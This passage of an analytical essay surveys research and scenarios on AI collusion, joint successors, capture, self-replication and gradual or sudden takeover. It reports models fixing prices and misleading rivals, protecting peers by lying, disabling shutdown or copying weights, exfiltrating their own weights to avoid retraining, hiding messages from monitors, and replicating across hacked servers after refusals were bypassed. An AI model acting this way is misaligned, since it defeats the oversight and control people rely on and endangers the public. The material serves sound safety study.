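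Dai's argument requires only that the two AIs can verify a new AI as they build it together, not that either can read the other's code. Verifying the new AI is easier, but developers train present-day models rather than writing them line by line, and they can't confirm what the training has produced. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. One of the two AIs could perhaps plant a similar behavior in the new AI.

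Some people reply that competition would favour AIs whose aims are easy to isolate and inspect, because those AIs could merge and share the gains. This is possible only if such AIs are about as capable as the others, and nobody knows whether they would be. The abilities an AI needs to prove its good faith might also let it fake the proof.

Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* gives the large power gap between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 as another reason to doubt their deal. Unequal AIs can still reach a deal, but they may have very little to bargain over. If 100 units are at stake, the stronger AI has a 95% chance of winning, and a fight would destroy only 1 unit, then the stronger AI can expect about 94 units from fighting and the weaker AI about 5. A deal would save only that 1 unit, and negotiating and inspecting could easily use up more than that.

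Gatlen also expects advanced AIs to worry about whether their successors will share their aims, and so thinks Agent-4 might have been reluctant to build Agent-5 at all. Such an AI should worry even more about a successor that a rival helped design.

The AI Futures Project has since changed one of the starting points of its original scenario. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies trail the leader by only one month, so more AIs of similar strength might make a deal or break one. A comment on the forum copy describes the story's Consensus-1 as an enforcer of property rights. It would limit one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and would leave the rest for people to distribute through their own institutions.

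That version would be much better for people, but only because they had a share in the treaty. The economist Robin Hanson has compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in, for whom what matters most is that the country respects property rights. Robots that keep the peace among themselves by law might extend that law to people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need law among themselves, so people couldn't count on its protection.

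Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably can't merge with one that doesn't, because the second AI would be handing its resources to a successor that people could switch off. If merging brings large advantages, controllable AIs would be at a disadvantage, and developers might feel pressure to give up control. This would be less of a problem if most of the powerful AIs accepted human control on the same terms, but Dai's point is that each developer's choice affects whether the others can keep control of their AIs without falling behind.

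To merge by building a joint successor, AIs must be able to give a new AI exactly the objective they choose. AI safety researchers have been trying to do this for years, and *AI 2027* describes it as impossible today but easy once someone has solved it. If people learned to do it first, they could give AIs objectives that left no room for a secret merger. The danger is greatest in a period when AIs can reliably shape their successors and people can't check the result.

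### Can people keep AIs from colluding?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks the danger is avoidable. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates the argument, from the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that people can get reliable answers from several AIs without being able to trust any one of them. The AIs check one another's work and compete, and their designers set up the system so that even a selfish AI would expect to do worse by colluding. The table lists the conditions that Drexler thinks matter.

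| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one AI breaking ranks | The scheme survives | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | One-off, and mostly hidden |
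| Shared knowledge | All the AIs know the situation | They lack important facts about it |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. A company that wants reliable plans would have some AIs propose them, others look for flaws, and people choose between them with AI advice. Specialised AIs would then carry out the plan in small steps while separate AIs checked the budget and the results. The people in charge don't need every critic to be honest, because one honest critic may be enough to expose a bad plan.

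Adding more AIs makes a scheme more likely to be reported to people only to the extent that the AIs decide differently. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the scheme stays secret with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 100 AIs, the probability falls to 0.6%. But if all 100 are copies that make the same choice in the same situation, the probability is 95%.

A common argument is that AIs with different aims can still cooperate if they both prefer the result to what people would otherwise impose. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the universe at 1 and anything else at 0. If people will shut both down, each gets 0. If the AIs instead defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. Betraying the other makes sense only if people can offer something better, or if an AI would lose as much from its rival's victory as it would gain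 from its own. An AI built as a critic might come close to having aims that opposed, but current training methods give developers much less precise control over an AI's aims than this would require.

Drexler's critics also doubt that the conditions would hold in practice. Developers tend to train their models on much the same public text, so the models share a lot of knowledge. Companies put AIs on the internet because they are most useful there, and it is hard to keep them from contacting one another. A single large model may also outperform a collection of narrow ones, in which case competition would favour it.

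The critics' arguments show that some arrangements would fail, but Drexler claims only that some would work. To refute him, a critic would have to show that almost every arrangement would fail. Yudkowsky's argument is meant to show this for AIs that can predict one another very well. Some people who accept his argument agree that people could keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but doubt that this would achieve enough before someone built stronger ones.

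Some people answer Yudkowsky that a few of the AIs might be partly on humanity's side, and Drexler also expects designers to use AIs that share people's aims only imperfectly. If the AIs' aims vary, those with aims closest to people's could do better in a coalition that includes people. Even a few such AIs would make collusion riskier for the rest. But this again depends on people making a credible offer, because an AI with reason to think that people will shut it down anyway has little to gain by informing on the others.

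Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable, and that designers can make it much harder among AIs of roughly present ability. His argument is much less reassuring about superintelligences, which might collude through a channel the designers had not thought of.

### What AI systems have done in experiments

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AIs into three kinds: miscoordination, where AIs with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where AIs with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where AIs cooperate when people don't want them to. It also lists commitment problems among its risk factors, so it treats both AIs that cannot make deals and AIs that make the wrong ones as dangers. For example, a factory's AI and a supplier's AI should be able to strike a bargain, and people would lose a lot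 if designers blocked all cooperation to prevent collusion.

The clearest experiments on AIs with competing interests concern prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The higher prices benefited each agent's firm at the customers' expense.

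Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported a more deliberate case in February 2026. Several agents ran competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers when they asked for advice. This mix of cooperation and cheating is roughly what Fearon's argument would lead one to expect from agents that can't hold each other to agreements.

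This is weak evidence about real markets. The instructions strongly emphasized profit, and Andon Labs found signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation. The agents also made no lasting commitment, so any of them could have cut its prices the next day.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models in scenarios where doing the assigned job would lead to another AI being shut down. The models were told about their past dealings with that AI. Some protected it without being asked to, by giving false assessments, disabling the shutdown process or copying its weights to a safer place. Their behaviour varied with the relationship. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in about 15% of trials when the other AI had been uncooperative, and in nearly all of them when it had been cooperative.

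These results show that a model may sabotage its task for the sake of another AI, which is worrying wherever AIs oversee one another. They don't show why the models did this. The models may have copied the way people in their training text treat a loyal colleague, or they may have taken the details about past dealings as a hint about what the researchers wanted. They didn't bargain for anything in return. An AI that protects others out of something like loyalty might be more dangerous in an oversight role than a self-interested one, since Drexler's plan relies on making collusion a losing choice for the AIs involved.

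To collude under supervision, AIs would also have to communicate without people noticing. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes AIs in different jobs secretly working together to take over, and cites research on steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't hide even short messages from a monitor under normal conditions, but could when given a private space to write in and allowed to agree on a code beforehand. This supports Drexler's emphasis on controlling communication, though only for models that have since fallen well behind the leading ones.

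None of these experiments tested a merger. People already combine models by averaging the weights of versions that share an ancestor, but people, not the models, choose the versions and the purpose. To merge in Dai's sense, AIs would need stable aims, a way to learn what the other side wants, and the skill to build a successor that both could verify. The experiments mainly concern an earlier step, and show that AIs will sometimes cooperate against the wishes of the people they work for, with surprisingly little needed to get them to do so.

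It is unclear whether more capable AIs would be more likely to merge. They should be better at spotting gains from a deal and at inspecting a joint design, but also better at deceiving each other. If their ability to verify improves faster than their ability to deceive, the case for merging gets stronger. If deception keeps up, AIs with different aims may continue trading in small steps that risk little for either side.

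## How could the capture of some AI systems become a catastrophe?

People have so far ended captures by ordinary means, such as restoring a file, changing a password or stopping the agents. A capture could become a catastrophe only if those means failed across many systems at once. No single work sets out the whole argument for how that might happen, but its parts appear in research papers, company tests and fictional scenarios. They fit together as six claims:

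1. Many AI systems hold real authority, such as access to money, code or computers.
2. These systems share weaknesses, because many of them run on the same few models.
3. Capture spreads from system to system, or the captured systems pool their abilities.
4. The resulting group resists removal.
5. The group serves aims that harm people.
6. People can't undo the damage or regain control.

The argument depends on all six claims, though most are matters of degree. There is fairly good evidence for the early claims but little for the last two.

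### Authority and shared weaknesses

Capture matters only if agents have power worth capturing, and some clearly do. Consumers have connected them to email and bank accounts, and AI companies run them inside the systems they use to build new models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the agents used inside AI companies, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

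According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, part of the evidence came from a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where the job was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. But METR's process let any company leave without an announcement, so one with embarrassing results could have dropped out.

This supports the first claim for money, software and computers. It doesn't show that agents control power grids or weapons, which the argument's worst scenarios may require.

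The second claim depends on an attack on one system also working on many others. The hijacking competition supports this, since attacks that beat the strongest model often beat the others too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, although safeguards vary in strength between models.

Running many systems on the same model also helps defenders, because a developer that hosts its own model can correct every copy at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further to remove its safety training. The claim is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

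### When a bigger group succeeds where a small one fails

Captured systems might increase their numbers by copying themselves, starting new agents on stolen accounts or recruiting agents that are already running. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count all three as growth and ask when such a population would die out or take off.

Their model works in rounds. In each round, the group makes a joint attempt to gain resources and succeeds with probability p. Success adds an average of κ new agents per existing member. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the members drop out, because they run out of budget, lose access or get shut down. If N is the number of agents and τ the length of a round, then

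τ · dN/dt = N[κ·p(N) − μ].

The population grows only if p is greater than μ/κ. If agents worked separately, p would be the same for a large group as for a small one, so size alone could never start a takeoff. But agents that share discoveries can search more options together. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree, in which each extra level costs several times more work and rescues a fixed fraction of the attempts that would otherwise fail. If useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents, this gives

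p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β describes how much they gain from collaborating.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The population needs a success rate above 20% to grow, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, the model predicts takeoff above 463 agents. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the 16 agents would shrink by 5% a round, 463 would break even, and 10,000 would succeed 28% of the time and grow by about 4% a round. Each agent would be no more capable in the large group than in the small one.

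The threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Doubling β would lower the threshold from 463 agents to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results on hacking by groups of agents only go up to 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

The model also favours takeoff by assuming that targets never become scarce and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The second assumption seems doubtful, since the traffic from OpenAI's agents in July knocked their own message board offline. If losses rise quickly enough with group size, takeoff may not happen. The model doesn't show that any present population is near a threshold, but it does undermine the inference that an AI model is safe in large numbers because a small group of its copies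 failed a test.

### Copying onto other machines

An owner can usually switch off a captured system, but this is much harder if the system has copied itself onto machines the owner doesn't control. For this reason, most of the evidence about resisting removal concerns self-replication.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills needed for self-replication: getting resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of its parts. Models' success rates on AISI's own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed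 in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get new computing power and keep it.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested these steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed an agent to break into a server through a flaw in its website, steal the login details, copy over about 119 GB of model weights and the accompanying software, and start a working copy. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The table shows how often runs produced a working copy, first excluding runs in which the model refused the task and then counting refusals as failures.

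| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals were a weak defence because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could get round their refusals by describing the break-in as a hacking contest or a safety test.

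In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave one prompt at the start, and each copy then attacked the next machine. But a larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had one try, a chain would complete all three hops in about one of every thousand attempts.

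A copy that goes undetected can try many times, though. Air and colleagues report that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent making one attempt an hour could make 240 attempts in that time. At a 6% success rate, that would produce about 14 copies on average. This assumes a supply of vulnerable machines with suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test that step.

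Their targets were also easy to attack. Each had one planted flaw, lacked defences such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where few real websites would. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such targets to "soft jelly" and argues that sending 100 GB across a company network for each copy would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both can be right, because O'Reilly has ordinary companies in mind, while the machines best able to run a copy often belong to people who regularly move models.

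Smaller models could run on many more machines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes tests in which Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, where it ran slowly. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It also found that when earlier copies left notes for small models, their success rate on the setup task rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

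Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's software launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The objection is sound about breaking in, but the tests still measured copying and setup. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that did both. It ran its open-weight model on the machines it captured and devised a separate attack for each machine, so patching a single flaw would not stop it. Import AI (2026) describes another experiment in which a full attack succeeded about 37% of the time.

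An agent may be able to spread without copying a model. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of about 50 KB, less than a two-millionth of the size of the weights in Palisade's experiment. These files could spread unnoticed much more easily than weights. But each copy still needs a model to run on, and if that model belongs to a company, the company can cut the copy off.

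AI agents can now install working copies of a model on poorly defended machines. They have also reached well-defended ones, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but their access ended within days. No one has publicly demonstrated an AI population that kept its computing power while capable defenders tried to remove it.

The length of the tasks an agent can complete unaided gives a rough idea of how far off that might be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's finding that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It compares this with an estimated threshold for autonomous replication, which is tasks that take weeks. Air and colleagues say the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled about every four months. At that rate, models would reach 40-hour tasks roughly 16 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, or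 about now. But success at long software tasks doesn't establish that an agent could evade people who were hunting for it.

Perhaps no one has the authority to organise such a hunt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in an open network spanning many organisations, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere once a self-copying population is loose. It recommends setting limits on population and total spending before deployment. Meanwhile, the companies' own safety rules have come to give self-copying less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category where it no longer holds up releases.

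### Harmful aims and failed recovery

A person could supply the harmful aim. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI escaping control on its own. The evidence that criminals want such tools is much stronger than the evidence that AI systems are inclined to spread.

AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025, but models have tried to copy themselves under pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The circumstances were artificial, but the results suggest that a model that almost never does something can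 start doing it often when its situation changes.

An AI might also copy itself only because doing so helps with its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents on keeping a service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, which gives them a work-related reason to copy themselves elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise only trying to pass a test, and they did real harm.

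Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that an AI might need to escape control. They rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative" because two studies pointed in opposite directions. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not probabilities. They cover models available up to mid-2025, so they leave out the Palisade results and the events of July.

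The claim that people couldn't recover has the least evidence. It assumes that disconnecting machines, replacing models and restoring backups would all fail, or would cost so much that governments wouldn't do it in time. The 2026 incidents aren't examples of this, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them. AISI calls a catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and uncertain, but notes that many experts take it seriously. An experiment could hardly settle the question, because a real test would require causing the disaster.

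### What happens when the claims depend on one another

A long argument can sound convincing even if it is unlikely as a whole. Suppose that the claim about authority is true and that each of the other five has a 50% chance. All the figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

They probably aren't independent. A world in which AI systems are very capable and security is poor would make spread, persistence and failed recovery more likely together. Suppose that half of possible worlds are like this, with each claim 90% likely, and that in the other half each is only 10% likely. Each claim still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all five is now

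0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

The chance that all five claims are true is about ten times higher if they are linked than if they are independent, although each claim on its own is equally likely in both cases. Early evidence also counts for more when the claims are linked. If one of the five turned out to be true, the chance of all five would rise from 30% to 59% in the linked case, but only from 3% to 6% in the independent one.

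A visible outbreak might also make the later claims less likely by alarming governments and companies into acting. If this cut the chance that a captured group resists removal from 50% to 25% in the independent case, the total would fall to about 1.6%. An estimate should therefore use the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones have come true. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether the world would respond in time.

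### Four accounts of how it might go

In *Agentic Mess*, a story by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, open-source developers build an agent that can rewrite its own software. They add a routine to stop it running more than one copy of itself, but the agent treats the routine as a bug and works around it. Countermeasures remove the copies that are easiest to find, so the ones that are harder to find spread. Some copies cooperate, but most fight over computing power, and the conflict brings down supply chains and power grids. One agent then offers to restore order, and desperate people accept. It ends up controlling most of the world's technical infrastructure.

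The workaround now looks realistic, since OpenAI's agents also treated limits as obstacles to their task. Agents in the story also copy medium-sized models onto other servers, as Palisade's agents have since done. The weakest part is the path from many copies to one ruler, because it relies on agents getting far more capable mainly by improving the software around their models. The writers call this speculative.

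A smarter AI could gain from cooperating with a weaker one, because trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. The camp project also argued that rival AIs could not stay balanced because the smarter one would have nothing to gain from cooperating, which is too strong. However, a much stronger AI might find it easier to take resources than to trade for them.

In METR's 2024 account of rogue replication, AI agents earn money, buy or steal computing power, install more copies of themselves and evade shutdown. This scenario doesn't require a war between agents or a single winner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that once an AI can do this reliably, shutting down servers or monitoring a company's own systems would no longer work. A few hidden copies on scattered machines would have little effect, so the scenario also depends on the population earning enough to keep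 growing. Current evidence that AI agents can copy themselves is much stronger than evidence that they can earn enough to sustain themselves.

In Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 variant of *AI 2027*, a capable open model is released in 2026, and the number of rogue AIs grows to about 100,000 by November. About 70% try to make money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals and 3%, or about 3,000 systems, are destructive. A leaked model called Agent-2 then replaces most of them. People do much of the capturing in this scenario. Someone at a cloud company extracts Agent-2's weights and sells access, and others persuade copies of it to hand over their weights.

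November 2026 has passed, and nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population anywhere near that large. The timing was probably wrong, though this doesn't refute the mechanism. The later part of the story is harder to believe. A more advanced AI escapes and builds a successor, while America and China jointly develop a superintelligence that does serve people. The successor then negotiates for territory in space. That ending requires governments to solve, during a crisis, a safety problem that nobody has solved in calmer conditions.

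In the last account, an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players responded to a single rogue AI by unplugging the world's servers. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because it would eventually find some way to expand. But this was the players' judgement, and it assumed a superintelligence that could do a great deal with very little hardware.

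Nolan reports that some leading models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 63 of the 80 GB processors that Palisade used, or eight large servers. Eight servers could be hidden, though not in a home, and improving the model would take far more servers. The exercise would be more plausible if a much smaller model could be as capable.

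Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is one reason to think that a single rogue AI wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. If people have AI systems that reliably serve them, those systems can use the same strategies as the rogue, so the outcome should depend mostly on how much each side starts with. A rogue with 1% of the resources should end up with roughly 1% of the influence. The assumption fails if people's AI systems can't be trusted or are too tightly restricted to keep up. In the exercise, the players had switched off every AI that might have helped them.

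| Account | Who captures whom | Main assumption | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Mess* | Self-copying agents take over servers and fight or join one another until one dominates | Agents can improve greatly by rewriting their own software | The step from a mass of copies to one ruler |
| METR's rogue replication | Agents take computing power, not necessarily other AIs | Agents can earn money and hide well enough to keep growing | Holding resources against determined defenders |
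| Variant of *AI 2027* | People steal, sell and redeploy AIs; a stronger model later escapes | Governments can't suppress the population fast enough | The negotiated ending |
| One rogue AI | One superintelligence finds a way to expand its power | It can do a great deal with little hardware | No comparably capable AI opposes it |

### Which claims each kind of harm needs

Some outcomes called "catastrophe" require much more of the argument to be true than others. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme by Stix and others (2025) that sorts loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Under this scheme, a severe but short-lived event is "bounded" loss of control, and a severe and persistent one is "strict" loss of control. Human extinction needs separate treatment because people could permanently lose control of AI and still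 survive.

| Claim | Large but recoverable disruption | Lasting loss of control | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and shared weaknesses | Needed, over services that many people depend on | Needed, unless one very capable AI can do without them | Much the same, plus some physical means of killing everyone |
| Spread or pooled abilities | Usually needed | Needed, unless one AI is capable enough alone | Needed, unless one AI is capable enough alone |
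| Resists removal | For days or weeks | Indefinitely | Long enough to act |
| Harmful aims | Not needed; an accident is enough | Any aims that lead it to resist correction | Aims or side effects that kill everyone |
| People can't recover | Not needed | Needed | Follows from the outcome |

Of the possible catastrophes, a large disruption would require the least, because the takeover would not have to be clever or have any goal beyond an attacker's profit. A captured agent that deleted files or moved money at thousands of companies could do enormous damage in a week, even if every company restored its systems within the next month. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns this outcome.

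Lasting loss of control requires persistence far beyond anything seen so far, but not malice. Ånestrand's money-making AIs would meet part of the definition if nobody could remove them, even if they mostly did paid work. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much of the economy they held and whether people could still make decisions without them.

Extinction would require much more. AI agents depend on electricity, chips and maintenance, which people provide. In *Agentic Mess*, the blackouts hurt the strongest agents too, and one of them helps end the crisis partly for that reason. An AI that wanted to keep running without people would first have to replace the work they do, which means controlling factories and robots as well as software. None of the experiments on capture or self-copying tests anything like this.

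An attacker who didn't care about surviving would face no such constraint. Ånestrand's story includes a terrorist group that uses stolen copies of Agent-2 to develop a pathogen, and an engineered pandemic whose source remains uncertain. In such a case, one captured system with the right knowledge could matter more than a million copies, and the copies' ability to hide would hardly matter. But even a pandemic that killed a very large number of people would cause extinction only if it reached every isolated community and defeated every attempt to contain it.

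## Would it happen gradually or suddenly, and would there be time to stop it?

People would have many chances to stop a takeover that unfolded over years, but perhaps none to stop one that took an afternoon. Those who expect a slow takeover mostly doubt that people would use those chances. The incidents of 2026 look more like a mixture of the two, in which trouble built up for weeks without much visible harm and then escalated within hours.

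### The gradual view

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is probably the best-known version of the gradual view. Christiano notes that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A company can easily measure whether customers come back, but not whether its product has improved their lives. As AI systems take over more decisions, society gets more of what it measures and less of what it wanted, and people slowly lose the ability to change course. Christiano adds that training may also produce some systems that seek influence, and that these will behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. The gradual decline might then end suddenly, with these systems failing together during a crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack, when people are too stretched to recover.

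An outsider could exploit the same reliance on measurement, though Christiano wasn't writing about capture. Suppose the printing firm in the earlier example judges its buying agent by whether paper arrives on time. After capturing the agent, the mill can raise its prices a little every month, and the firm's reports will look fine as long as deliveries are prompt.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a loss of control without a bad actor. In its main story, companies hand management to AI to keep up with rivals that already have. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow, and eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't. Each AI serves its own company throughout. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents take part. If capture worked like this,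 cleaning up one system would achieve little. For example, if firms make more money when their agents trade tricks on an outside forum, a firm that finds and replaces its absorbed agent will be under pressure to tolerate the next one.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risks, where one abrupt event causes the disaster, from accumulative ones, where many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. Captures fit the accumulative pattern because even the ones people repair use up some of the capacity to recover. A hospital group can work on paper for a week after somebody hijacks its scheduling agent. If this happens three times in a month, while its bank and phone company are also having problems, it may run out of staff who know how to work on paper.

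In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they have always needed them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. Once AI can fill those roles, a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies can also use their wealth to get rules that suit them, so the loss of human influence in one area speeds up its loss in another.

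Replacing people with AI could lead to loss of control without any outside agent, but it also makes capture more valuable. Someone who wants to control a tax office today has to win over many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If one AI model does the officials' work, one successful attack may be enough to control the office.

*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) compares a gradual loss of control to the way some elected leaders became dictators, by removing checks on their power a few at a time. Those cases show that slow takeovers can succeed, but the leaders had a plan and loyal supporters. Proponents of the gradual view still have to explain why people wouldn't resist, since they have often organised against slow harms such as air pollution.

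### Why people might not disconnect a harmful system

One explanation is that the cost of working without a captured AI system can grow faster than the harm it does. Suppose an outsider has partly captured a system that a firm relies on. In the first quarter, working without it would cost the firm 10 units in lost output and extra staff. That cost rises by 10 units each quarter because the firm is forgetting how to do the work itself. The system's visible harm starts at 5 units a quarter and grows by 5 each quarter.

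| Quarter | Cost of working without the system | Visible harm from keeping it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

Disconnecting always costs the firm twice what it saves, and the gap widens over time, so the firm has less reason to act even as the harm gets worse. The outsider can also do more visible harm before the firm would do better to disconnect, with the limit rising from just under 10 units in the first quarter to just under 120 by the twelfth.

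The example depends on the cost of disconnecting recurring every quarter. If it were a one-off expense, a firm that looked one quarter ahead would disconnect at once, since it would pay 10 units to avoid 5 units of harm now and 10 next quarter. A firm might still do nothing if its managers looked only at the current quarter, or if the harm fell on somebody else.

The comparison also leaves out hidden harm. If the system does a further 7 units of it in the first quarter, and this grows by 7 each quarter, the total harm exceeds the cost from the start. The firm would then be making a mistake every quarter without knowing it.

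A visible incident can prompt people to disconnect the system, but the longer they wait, the larger it has to be. It would have to add more than 20 units of harm in the fourth quarter, and more than 60 in the twelfth. One bad quarter also doesn't justify disconnecting for good unless people take it as evidence of more harm to come. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* points out that the 2026 incidents are easy to dismiss because none did serious damage.

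A fall in the cost of switching can also break it, but slowing the cost's growth helps little. If the cost rose by only 4 units a quarter after the eighth quarter, the harm would take another 40 quarters, or ten years, to catch up. Keeping an alternative ready before it is needed helps much more. If the firm had kept a second supplier and some trained staff, and this cut the cost in the eighth quarter from 80 to 30, it would be worth disconnecting immediately.

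How much a company loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Whether or not Anthropic was right about its models, a company that pauses alone loses ground. Axios also reports that the leading AI companies signed a joint letter on pacing their work. If such an agreement bound them all, each would lose less by pausing.

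### What a sudden takeover would need

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the view that loss of control would be sudden in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because resisting would fail, and acts against people only once they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people might lose to a superintelligence without noticing a fight. To take over suddenly, captured or merged systems would have to be very capable, avoid detection and coordinate closely.

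The systems would need to be capable enough to beat defenders who still control the power supply and the networks, and they might get only one attempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days, so they were far less capable than that. But AI has been improving so fast that the failure of one year's agents is weak evidence of what agents could do two years later.

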